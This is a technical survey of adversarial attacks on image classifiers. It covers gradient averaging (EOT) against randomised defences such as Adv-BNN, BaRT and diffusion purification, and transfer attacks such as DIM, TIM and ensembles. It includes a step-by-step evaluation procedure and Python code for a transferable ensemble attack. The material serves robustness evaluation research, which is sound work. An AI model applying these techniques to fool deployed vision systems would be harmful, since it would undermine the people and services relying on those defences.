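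Averaging gradients over a few mild transformations may change an attack's results very little. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At ε = 8/255, a single-step attack left the robot's success rate at 83.5%, while ten-step PGD cut it to 18.2%. To test whether gradient masking explained the gap, they averaged two gradients per PGD step, using random shifts of up to two pixels and small changes in brightness. This lowered the success rate by a further 1.7 points on average, and they concluded that masking was not the cause. The test is weak evidence for that, because averaging over two slightly shifted copies does little to smooth a noisy gradient. The success rate under plain PGD was also uncertain by almost 25 points on one of the four groups of tasks.

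SecML-Torch uses the name for yet another method. Its "PGD with EoT" attacks a deterministic network whose loss surface is too jagged for ordinary gradients. At each step it samples 300 points near the current image, estimates a slope from the change in loss at each one, and averages the slopes. On five test images, accuracy was 100% under one version of PGD, 60% under a version that kept the best point it had found, and 20% under the averaged attack. Five images are too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows that averaging can help against a deterministic model if the attack samples different points. The Torchattacks version does not sample different points.

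### How many gradients it takes to get a sign right

An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so averaging helps to the extent that it makes that sign correct more often. How often the sign is correct depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which *signSGD (2018)*, a paper on training networks with sign steps, defines as the size of the entry's mean divided by the standard deviation of its noise. Ye and colleagues give the mean squared error of a gradient estimated from K independent draws as V/K, where V is the mean squared error of a single draw. The noise's standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of √K, and the ratio grows by the same factor.

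Suppose the ratio for one draw is 0.1, so that the noise is ten times as large as the signal. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance of a correct sign is Φ(0.1·√K), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Gradients averaged | Ratio after averaging | Sign correct (Gaussian noise) | Guaranteed minimum | Gain from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 54% | 53% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 56% | 54% | 11% |
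| 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 59% | 25% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 84% | 79% | 68% |

The guaranteed minimum follows from a bound in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), which holds for any noise whose distribution is symmetric with a single peak. The last column gives the expected rise in loss from one small step, as a percentage of the rise when every sign is correct. It assumes that all entries have the same ratio. A wrong sign cancels a correct one of equal size, so a step with 54% of its signs correct gives 54% − 46% = 8% of the full rise.

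Averaging two gradients, the library's default, raises the chance of a correct sign from 54% to 56%, which hardly justifies doubling the computation. Getting the sign right 95% of the time would take about 270 gradients. An attack doesn't need to get nearly every sign right at each step, because a step with many wrong signs still makes some progress and errors partly cancel over many steps. Entries with a stronger signal need far fewer gradients. At a ratio of 1, a single gradient gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and two give it 92% of the time.

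Measured results follow the same pattern, at least up to a point. In *DRIFT* (2025), the robust accuracy of a randomised defence fell when the attack went from 5 to 10 gradients per step, and fell again at 20.

### What averaging cannot remove

Even with a perfect average, the attacker has to choose one change that works on random numbers the model has not yet drawn. This matters a great deal for diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before passing the result to the classifier. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) purified the same image with different random numbers and found that the purifier's changes had a correlation of only 0.22. The correlation was 0.93 when they fixed the random numbers and used slightly different input images.

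Liu and Wei split measured robustness into a part that remains when the random numbers are fixed and a part that exists only because the attacker cannot predict them. They count the second part as gradient masking and argue that EOT cannot remove it. In earlier work that they cite, diffusion purification had a robust accuracy of 46.84% on CIFAR-10 against PGD with EOT, but only 16.8% in an evaluation that fixed the random numbers. The lower figure assumes that the attacker knows which random numbers the model will draw. Under the usual threat model for randomised defences, the attacker knows only their distribution, so the unpredictability is a real obstacle as long as the defender can keep the draws secret.

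## Testing randomised defences: more samples or more steps

An evaluator attacking a randomised model can compute only a limited number of gradients. They can average several at each step, as EOTPGD does, or take more steps with one gradient each, as plain PGD does. Averaging clearly did better in the first test of EOTPGD, but in later work extra steps often did just as well.

### The Adv-BNN test

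Zimmermann attacked the Adv-BNN network that its designers had released for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. For comparison, Zimmermann also adversarially trained an ordinary network with fixed weights, tuning the training until that network was more robust than the baseline in the Adv-BNN paper. The third network was an Adv-BNN trained on examples from the averaged attack. All attacks ran for 150 steps.

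| Attack | Ordinary network, adversarially trained | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 59.9% | 53.2% |
| ε = 0.035, one gradient per step | 30.6% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| ε = 0.035, averaged gradients | – | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| ε = 0.07, one gradient per step | 10.8% | 21.1% | 31.2% |
| ε = 0.07, averaged gradients | – | 8.6% | 13.4% |

When the attack used one gradient per step, Adv-BNN seemed to beat the ordinary network by 7 points at the smaller budget and 10 at the larger. Averaging gradients removed the lead at the smaller budget and reversed it at the larger. The third network kept a small lead under the averaged attack, which Zimmermann thought might be due to the choice of training settings. The one-gradient attack also overstated this network's accuracy the most, by almost 18 points at ε = 0.07.

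Zimmermann doesn't give the number of gradients in each average, so we don't know how many times more computation the stronger attack used. Running for more than 150 steps did not increase the success rate, which seems to rule out that plain PGD only needed more steps. But Zimmermann doesn't give the step size either, and smaller steps might have changed the result.

### Five defences that fell without averaging

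Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already used averaged gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to break three randomised defences, with attacks that succeeded on every image. One defence classifies 30 random crops of an image and takes a majority vote. Another rescales the image to a random size and pads it with zeros, and the third switches off random units in each layer of the network.

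Many evaluators concluded that testing a randomised defence always requires EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) checked this by repeating the three attacks with one sample per step. They did the same for two attacks by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) that had also relied on averaging. One targeted a network layer that keeps only its k largest values. This layer isn't random, but the attack had averaged gradients from many points near the image. The other targeted a detector that adds noise to an image and flags it if the prediction is suspiciously stable.

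| Defence | Original attack (steps × samples) | Success | Steps without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random unit removal | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping the k largest values | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

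Gao and colleagues explain this by saying that an iterative attack already averages over the randomness from one step to the next. That fits the three defences for which they reduced the step size (for random cropping, to a hundredth of its original value), but not random rescaling. According to the supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the step size for rescaling stayed at 0.1 with a budget of 8/255. The range allowed for each pixel value is then only 0.063 wide, so every step sends the value to one end or the other. Nothing accumulates across steps, so a gradient from a single draw must have been good enough by itself.

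Another test used a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 50 steps with one sample and 10 steps with five samples both succeeded on 100% of images in untargeted attacks and 99.0% in targeted ones. Because these rates are at or near the maximum, the test could hardly have shown a difference between the two settings.

### Why the split often matters little

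A short calculation shows when steps and samples are interchangeable. Suppose an attack can compute B gradients and takes k steps with m samples each, so that B = k·m. Suppose also that the mean gradient for one pixel value is positive and constant, and let r be the signal-to-noise ratio of a single gradient.

With Gaussian noise, an average of m gradients has the correct sign with probability Φ(r√m). For a weak signal this is approximately

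Φ(r√m) ≈ 1/2 + r√m / √(2π)

A correct sign moves the value up by α and a wrong one moves it down by α, so the average movement per step is α·r·√(2m/π). Over k steps, the steady movement and the random wandering around it are:

drift ≈ k·α·r·√(2m/π)

random walk ≈ α·√k

Dividing the first by the second gives

drift / random walk ≈ r·√(2km/π) = r·√(2B/π)

The step size cancels, and k and m appear only as their product. The ratio therefore depends on the total number of gradients, however the attacker divides them between samples and steps. To reach a ratio of 2, the attack needs about 6.3/r² gradients, or 630 when r is 0.1.

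This table gives the results without the weak-signal approximation, for r = 0.1 and B = 1,000. The formula predicts a ratio of 2.5 in every row.

| Steps × samples | Drift | Random walk | Ratio | Step size for a drift of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 79.7α | 31.5α | 2.5 | 0.10/255 |
| 100 × 10 | 24.8α | 9.7α | 2.6 | 0.32/255 |
| 10 × 100 | 6.8α | 2.3α | 3.0 | 1.17/255 |

Heavy averaging has a small advantage because the sign function discards the size of each gradient, and averaging first loses less of that information. The last column matters more in practice, since the step size has to grow roughly in proportion to √m to cover the same distance. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where plain PGD worked best with small steps and EOT with larger ones. They suspected that less noisy gradients allow an attack to take larger steps safely.

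Two attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take different amounts of time. An attacker can compute all the gradients for one step in parallel if they fit in memory, but has to run the steps one after another. With enough memory, averaging more samples per step is therefore faster than taking more steps with the same total number of gradients.

### Where the calculation fails

The calculation ignores clipping, which matters when steps are large relative to ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that has touched an edge can then take only nine positions. In the long run, each position is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the next one further from the correct edge, where p is the probability of a correct sign. For r = 0.1 and one sample per step, the value ends up, on average, only 26% of the way from the centre to the correct edge, and further steps don't improve on that. Averaging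 ten samples per step raises the figure to about 65%, as does keeping one sample and cutting the step size to 0.5/255.

An attack can stop improving at one step size even though a smaller one would improve it further. This may have happened to Zimmermann's one-gradient attack after 150 steps.

When the loss is curved, the mean gradient changes as the attack moves. Ten heavily averaged steps each start in an accurate direction but may go too far, while a hundred less averaged steps can adjust as the gradient changes. When skewed noise gives the most common draw the opposite sign to the mean gradient, extra steps only repeat the error, and averaging is the only remedy.

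Under heavy randomness, r can be so small that a one-sample attack would need thousands of tiny steps. Gao and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies (500 in their tests). When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, plain PGD did well when given more steps. At 0.5, which is 16 times the attacker's budget, averaging clearly helped. Targeted attacks with 100 steps and ten samples succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one sample.

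Both figures are for the best of several step sizes, the smallest of which was 0.5/255. The suggested step size in the table above is 0.1/255 for 1,000 single-sample steps at r = 0.1, so a smaller step might have narrowed the gap. There was no such gap with a milder defence that injected random noise, where 10 steps with 10 samples and 100 steps with one sample both came close to 100%. Gao and colleagues conclude that EOT is worth the extra computation only when a defence is random enough, and that targeted attacks benefit more because their stricter goal requires more precise gradients.

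### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing protects a model only to the extent that it disrupts the model's own predictions. They call a model invariant if the random transformation never changes its answer, and attacking such a model is no harder than attacking it without the defence. Developers normally train on transformed images to recover lost accuracy, which makes the model more invariant and removes some of the protection.

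They prove this for a simple case in which each input is a single number. The two classes have means of −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses only the sign. The attacker can shift the number by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The last column of this table is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Correct without attack | Of these, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
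|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defence seems to help until retraining and voting undo the gain. Robust accuracy is usually measured over all inputs, and by that measure the defence changes nothing. The model now fails, even without an attack, on inputs where an attack would otherwise have succeeded. The exact match in robust accuracy depends on the attacker's budget, but the example shows why an attack success rate should always be reported with the clean accuracy.

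Their experiments on real images support the same conclusion, though less clearly. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 14.7%, and targeted attacks on it succeeded 1.1% of the time. After training on noisy images, its accuracy was 77.9% and the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time. But 14.7% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, and a model that barely responds to the image is hard to steer towards a chosen label. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about models that already work well. It is still a good reason for evaluators to test a randomised defence only after its developers have restored its accuracy.

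### BaRT: better gradients before more of them

BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses much more randomness than the defences above. It picks several transformations from a pool of 25, including blurring, noise, swirling and compression, and applies them in random order with random strengths. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

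Some of these transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real transformation forwards but computes its gradient through a smooth substitute. Their substitutes were small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested several substitutes on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each attack used 40 steps of PGD with averaging and a budget of 16/255. The table gives robust accuracy.

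| Source of the gradients | Nearly full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Transformations treated as if they did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Using the imitation networks worked worse than ignoring the transformations. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't imitate a crop, which may move parts of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. Averaging can't fix this kind of error because it cancels only the part that varies from draw to draw.

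Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger defence of the same type, using only transformations with usable gradients and tuning their settings for robustness. With exact gradients available, the remaining difficulty was noise:

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with ten-sample averaging | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with averaging | 70.8% | 33.8% |
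| Their improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The improved attack made three changes to averaged PGD. It averaged the logits over the random draws and applied a margin loss to the average, instead of averaging separate cross-entropy losses. It halved the gradients passing through the network's main blocks, which gave more weight to those passing through the shortcuts around them. It also added momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step and so averages over steps without drawing more samples. Momentum alone reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 23%, while the other two changes together, without momentum, reduced it to 51%.

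The stronger attacks generally had less variable gradients, which suggests that testers should try to reduce the noise before taking more samples. Even the improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. It differed from averaged PGD by 64 points on Imagenette but only 4 on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator can't assume a setup that works on one dataset will be adequate on another.

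AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. A randomised model may make that error by chance and classify the same image correctly the next time.

The random-transformation defence was also weaker than ordinary adversarial training under the improved attack. A network adversarially trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10.

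### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is harder still to test, because each gradient must pass through the whole denoising process, which often has about 100 steps. DiffPure, one of the first and best-known versions, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. To save memory, its evaluation used the adjoint method, which only approximates the gradient.

Gao and colleagues doubted this figure but couldn't test it fully, because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. They pointed out that DiffPure's developers had used only 100 steps and 20 to 30 samples, and expected that stronger attacks might break DiffPure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) raised another problem, that the adjoint method depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. The attack it recommends, PGD with averaging and gradients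 through the purifier, produced the 46.84% that Liu and Wei cite.

#### Exact gradients

More recent attacks have reduced the figure further. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute exact gradients by storing the image after each denoising step and recalculating the rest when needed. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of denoising steps. They used 100 attack steps and 20 samples per step on 510 CIFAR-10 images.

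With these settings, PGD with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 41.76%. An attack that also used 20 samples but treated the purifier as if it did nothing left accuracy at 86.08%, so the 44-point difference came from the quality of the gradients. For a related defence that purifies images with an energy-based model, switching to exact gradients reduced accuracy from 49.80% to 6.08%. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% and 34% on two classifiers, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% first reported, but the tests with exact gradients used only 100 images.

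Small programming errors can make supposedly exact gradients inaccurate. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that a rounding mismatch between the forward and backward passes can make the error as large as the gradient at DiffPure's usual settings. Another defence, MimicDiffusion, generates a new image and uses the input image only to guide the process. Earlier attacks missed the gradients through this guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included them and averaged 128 samples per step, accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even though the defence now took a majority vote.

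#### What counts as a failure

A randomised model's robust accuracy also depends on how many predictions the evaluator makes for each attacked image. On 256 CIFAR-10 images, Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 39.45% when the majority of ten purified copies decided the label, and at 17.19% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure. The higher figure suits a system that takes such a vote. If an attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs to succeed only once, as with a face login, the lower figure is more appropriate.

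A single prediction per image gives a noisy result. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images with one prediction per image and measured robust accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 predictions per image, the results ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found that 46.3% of their attacked images fooled DiffPure on some random draws but not others. Testing each image once therefore overestimated DiffPure's robustness to ten submissions of the same image by 17.9 percentage points.

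#### Does averaging mislead the attack?

Wang and colleagues make a more basic objection to EOT. Suppose brightening part of an image fools the model on half of the random draws, and darkening it fools the model on the other half. The two sets of gradients cancel, so an attack that averages them makes no progress, while an attack that picks either direction succeeds half the time. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging does worse than attacking one group when the best changes for the two groups are far enough apart. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives more weight to the gradients from those draws. At ε = 4/255, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for averaged PGD, and came close to its best result in 26 steps instead of 125.

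Kassis and colleagues dispute that this matters much in practice. They found an error in the gradient code behind those results and repeated the comparison with their own gradients. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, the selective attack left 38.28% accuracy and ordinary averaging left 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. Against another purifier, GDMP, the selective attack did clearly worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy where averaging left 16.80%. The cancellation is possible in principle, but these results give little reason to replace averaging when the gradients are correct. The case for a selective attack is also weaker when predictions are decided by majority vote, because fooling half of the draws isn't enough to change the majority.

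#### How many samples researchers use

Kassis and colleagues repeatedly estimated the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image purified by DiffPure and measured how much the estimates disagreed. The disagreement fell steeply up to about 64 samples per estimate and slowly after that. They regard 10 samples as a workable minimum and recommend at least 64 when accuracy matters most. In theory the noise keeps falling as 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, so the choice of 64 is a judgement about diminishing returns, based on a single image.

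Steadier gradients don't necessarily produce many more successful attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that going from one sample to five greatly improved attacks meant to transfer to other models, including DiffPure. Going from five to ten improved them little, and it took much longer because the extra samples did not fit in memory together. The calculation above would predict this small gain if much of the averaging was already happening across steps.

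Many recent evaluations still use few steps and samples. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test with 20 steps and 8 samples, chosen to balance attack strength against computation, with gradients calculated as if the purifier left its input unchanged. *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 88.56% on CIFAR-10 for a new purifier, using 20 steps, 20 samples and a one-step approximation of the gradient. In Du and colleagues' test, DiffPure's accuracy was almost as high with approximate gradients, but less than half as high with exact ones. TARO may hold up better because its approximation is different, but confirming its accuracy would require a test with exact gradients and more steps. *NADD* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using a purifier with only 38 denoising steps, which makes full gradients practical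 to compute, and averages 20 samples.

### Choosing samples, steps and step size

The following procedure combines these findings with the calculation above. Its numerical thresholds are rules of thumb.

1. **Get the gradients right.** Compute exact gradients through every part of the defence that has them. In the tests of BaRT and DiffPure, this made a difference of tens of points with the number of samples unchanged.

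2. **Decide what counts as a failure.** Use the same prediction rule as the deployed system, whether that is one prediction, a vote or several submissions. Save the finished adversarial examples and test them with new random draws. Increase the number of predictions per image until repeated tests agree.

3. **Measure the noise.** Average about 200 gradients at one point to get a reference. Then compute separate averages of 1, 5 and 20 gradients, and find the share p of their signs that match the reference. Sitawarin and colleagues used a similar measure. Do this for many images, both near the start of the attack and later on, because the noise can change along the way. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 gives a p of only about 54% for a single gradient, which is hard to tell from chance on one small image.

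4. **Choose the number of samples.** Start with one, as Gao and colleagues advise, since a simple attack that succeeds settles the matter cheaply. If it fails, increase the number until p is somewhere between 60% and 85%, or until the samples no longer fit in memory together. Beyond that range, extra steps are usually a better use of the budget because they also let the attack follow a curved loss.

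5. **Choose the step size and number of steps together.** Try step sizes such as 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 for a budget of 8/255, going lower if there is only one sample per step. A value moves by α(2p − 1) per step on average, so crossing the whole box takes about 2ε / (α(2p − 1)) steps. With α = 1/255, that is about 67 steps when p is 62% and 200 when p is 54%. Treat this as a minimum and plan for several times as many.

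6. **Check that the result has stopped changing.** Double the number of steps, then double the number of samples, then halve the step size while doubling the steps again. Make each change separately and compare results on the same images. With 256 images and a robust accuracy near 40%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a drop of one or two points may be chance. If accuracy falls clearly after any change, keep the new setting and repeat the checks.

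7. **Change the attack as well as its settings.** Averaged PGD left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence at 70.8% when a better attack could reach 6.3%. Before accepting a high figure, add momentum and try a margin loss on the averaged logits.

8. **Don't report the luckiest step.** Accuracy on a randomised model goes up and down even after the attack has stopped improving. In a 100-step attack on a diffusion purifier, *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 28.1% over steps 50 to 100 and a low of 21.9%. Choose the final step in advance, or the one with the highest average loss, and then measure accuracy with new random draws.

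## Making an attack carry over to unseen models: averaging over transformations and ensembles

An attacker who can compute gradients on a randomised target averages them to remove noise. Many attackers cannot compute the target's gradients, so they build an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and rely on transferability, the tendency of such examples to fool other models too. Averaging can improve transferability if it is done over different models, or over changes to the image that have a similar effect.

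### Transfer as generalisation

Making an attack transfer to an unseen model is like training a model to do well on data outside its training sample. The attacker optimises the image instead of the weights, the surrogates and transformations serve as the training sample, and the unseen target is the test case. An attack can therefore overfit by raising the surrogate's loss in ways that depend on peculiarities of that model.

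*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of transfer attacks under the same settings, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. A single full-sized step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%.

Besides overfitting, a single step could also transfer better because it moves every pixel value by the full budget. In a ten-step attack, the signs can flip between steps, leaving many values short of the limit. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) removed this difference by pushing each altered value to the limit after the attack. The single step still did better, fooling four unseen networks on an average of 61% of images, compared with 48% for ten-step PGD.

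Longer targeted attacks can overfit even more. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a 300-step attack on four convolutional networks at once made ResNet-50, one of the four, assign the chosen label to 99.7% of images. The rate was below 1% on each of four vision transformers, a different type of network.

### How much averaging can gain

A simple model shows how additional surrogates can help. Suppose that every network's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part shared by all networks, with squared length 0.1, and a part specific to that network and independent of the rest, with squared length 0.9. Because an image has thousands of values, independent directions are almost perpendicular, so their dot products are close to zero.

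Averaging N surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the squared length of the specific part to 0.9/N. The cosine similarity between this average and the target's gradient is then:

cosine similarity = 0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/N)

| Surrogates averaged | Cosine similarity | Signs that match the target's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 57% |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 60% |

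The last column assumes that gradient entries are roughly Gaussian, in which case the cosine similarity is also the fraction of a white-box step's gain that the attacker keeps. A small sign step computed on one surrogate raises the target's loss 10% as much as a step of the same size computed on the target itself. With four surrogates, the figure is 18%. It cannot exceed 32% with any number of surrogates, because part of the gradient is specific to the target.

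Transformed copies of a single surrogate help less than independent surrogates because their errors are correlated. Rotating or rescaling the image changes only some of the surrogate's specific part. If 0.6 of the 0.9 is common to all the copies and 0.3 varies independently, the similarity for M copies is 0.1 / √(0.7 + 0.3/M). Even with unlimited copies it reaches only 0.12, while two independent surrogates give 0.13. Stronger transformations may do better. If only 0.1 of the 0.9 were common to all the copies, the limit would be 0.22, provided the transformations left the part shared between models intact.

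On a deterministic surrogate without added transformations, EOTPGD is the same attack as PGD, so it transfers no better. On a randomised surrogate, it averages out the noise between draws but not the errors that all the draws share.

A defender can also try to reduce what the target model has in common with surrogate models. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that guesses at random on ordinary images and answers correctly only after the system adds a fixed pattern. Cancelling the pattern raises the model's loss quickly, but there is no reason to expect an ordinary surrogate's gradient to point in that direction. This defense targets transferred examples, and an attacker with white-box access could include the pattern in the attack.

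### The input-diversity attack

The input-diversity attack (DIM) changes the image's size and position before each gradient:

1. With a set probability, resize the current image by a random amount and pad it with zeros to a fixed size. Otherwise leave it alone.
2. Run the surrogate on the result and compute the loss.
3. Take the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels.
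4. Apply the sign step, clip the image and repeat with a new random draw.

Each step normally uses one draw, so the averaging happens across steps. Most versions add momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients:

g ← μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Here μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The attack then moves the input in the direction given by the sign of g.

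DIM resembles expectation over transformation but has a different purpose. The attacker transforms the image only to avoid relying on features that a small change would destroy, and doesn't expect anyone to resize it.

### The translation-invariant attack

The translation-invariant attack (TIM) is designed to produce an image that still fools the model when shifted by a few pixels in any direction. Computing a gradient for each shift would be slow, since even a 7 × 7 grid of shifts takes 49 gradients. TIM avoids this by assuming that a slightly shifted image has nearly the same gradient as the original. It can then compute one gradient and average shifted copies of it, which is the same as blurring the gradient.

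1. Compute the ordinary gradient on the unshifted image.
2. Blur it with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby shifts more weight than distant ones.
3. Apply the sign step to the blurred gradient, clip the image and repeat.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 2, −1, 2 and 2, and the kernel has weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The second entry becomes 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so that pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbours. The perturbation becomes smoother but follows the surrogate's gradient less closely.

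### Ensemble attacks

An ensemble attack runs the current image through several surrogate models, combines their outputs into one loss, and uses the gradient of that loss for the usual sign step. It can average the models' losses, logits or probabilities, and the choice affects how much each model influences the gradient.

Averaging losses gives the most weight to models that are already failing, while averaging logits weights every model equally. Averaging probabilities gives little weight to a model that is very confident, whether it is right or wrong, because its probabilities barely change.

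Averaging losses across models is the EOTPGD update with different models in place of random draws, so a wrapper that switches models on each forward pass turns the Torchattacks function into an ensemble attack. The version below also adds input diversity. It assumes that images are square and that the surrogate models share a label set and handle their own normalisation.

```python
import random
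import torch.nn as nn
import torch.nn.functional as F
import torchattacks

def resize_and_pad(x, smallest=0.9):
    full = x.shape[-1]
    size = random.randint(int(smallest * full), full)
    x = F.interpolate(x, size=(size, size),
                      mode="bilinear", align_corners=False)
    gap = full - size
    left, top = random.randint(0, gap), random.randint(0, gap)
    return F.pad(x, (left, gap - left, top, gap - top))

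class DiverseEnsemble(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, models, p=0.5):
        super().__init__()
        self.models = nn.ModuleList(models)
        self.p, self.turn = p, 0

    def forward(self, x):
        model = self.models[self.turn % len(self.models)]
        self.turn += 1
        return model(resize_and_pad(x) if random.random() < self.p else x)

attack = torchattacks.EOTPGD(
    DiverseEnsemble([model_a, model_b, model_c, model_d]),
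    eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, steps=10, eot_iter=4)
```

Setting `eot_iter` to a multiple of the number of surrogates makes each step use the same number of gradients from every surrogate. The attacker should test the finished images on a model that is not one of the surrogates.

### How well these attacks transfer

The table shows success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The transformer column is the average for the four vision transformers. All attacks below the second row include momentum, except any that use their own update rule.

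| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Transformers | Diffusion purification | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 16.0% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| TIM | 97.8% | 18.5% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 41.4% |
| DEM | 99.9% | 65.3% | 35.6% | 45.5% |
| Four-network ensemble | 99.4% | 54.4% | 20.6% | 43.4% |
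| Ghost networks | 99.3% | 24.7% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 94.8% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

DIM transfers to transformers much better than momentum alone, while TIM does slightly worse. Against diffusion purification, TIM does better than DIM, probably because a purifier removes fine noise more easily than TIM's smoother patterns. A tester who tried only undefended targets would rank the two attacks wrongly for this defence.

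DEM resembles EOTPGD with a transforming wrapper. It works like DIM but averages gradients at each step from several copies resized by different factors. It beat DIM by almost 25 points on transformers, though it also computed more gradients. Wang and colleagues did not equalise computation, and they recommend that future papers report how much computation they use.

The results for ghost networks fit the argument about correlated errors. This attack makes many copies of one surrogate by applying dropout and perturbing its shortcut connections. It transferred less than half as well to transformers as an ensemble of four separately designed networks did. OPS also starts from one surrogate but easily beats the ensemble, which seems to contradict the argument. It combines many transformation operators with random perturbations, so its gradients may vary enough to cancel much of the part specific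 to the surrogate. Extra computation may also explain part of its lead.

Transfer between different types of network used to be much weaker. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 targets in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DIM raised PGD's success rate from 49.0% to 85.4% on a similar convolutional network, but only from 2.3% to 7.1% on a vision transformer. They found no single example that fooled every model, and that an attack's ranking could change with the surrogate, the target or the budget.

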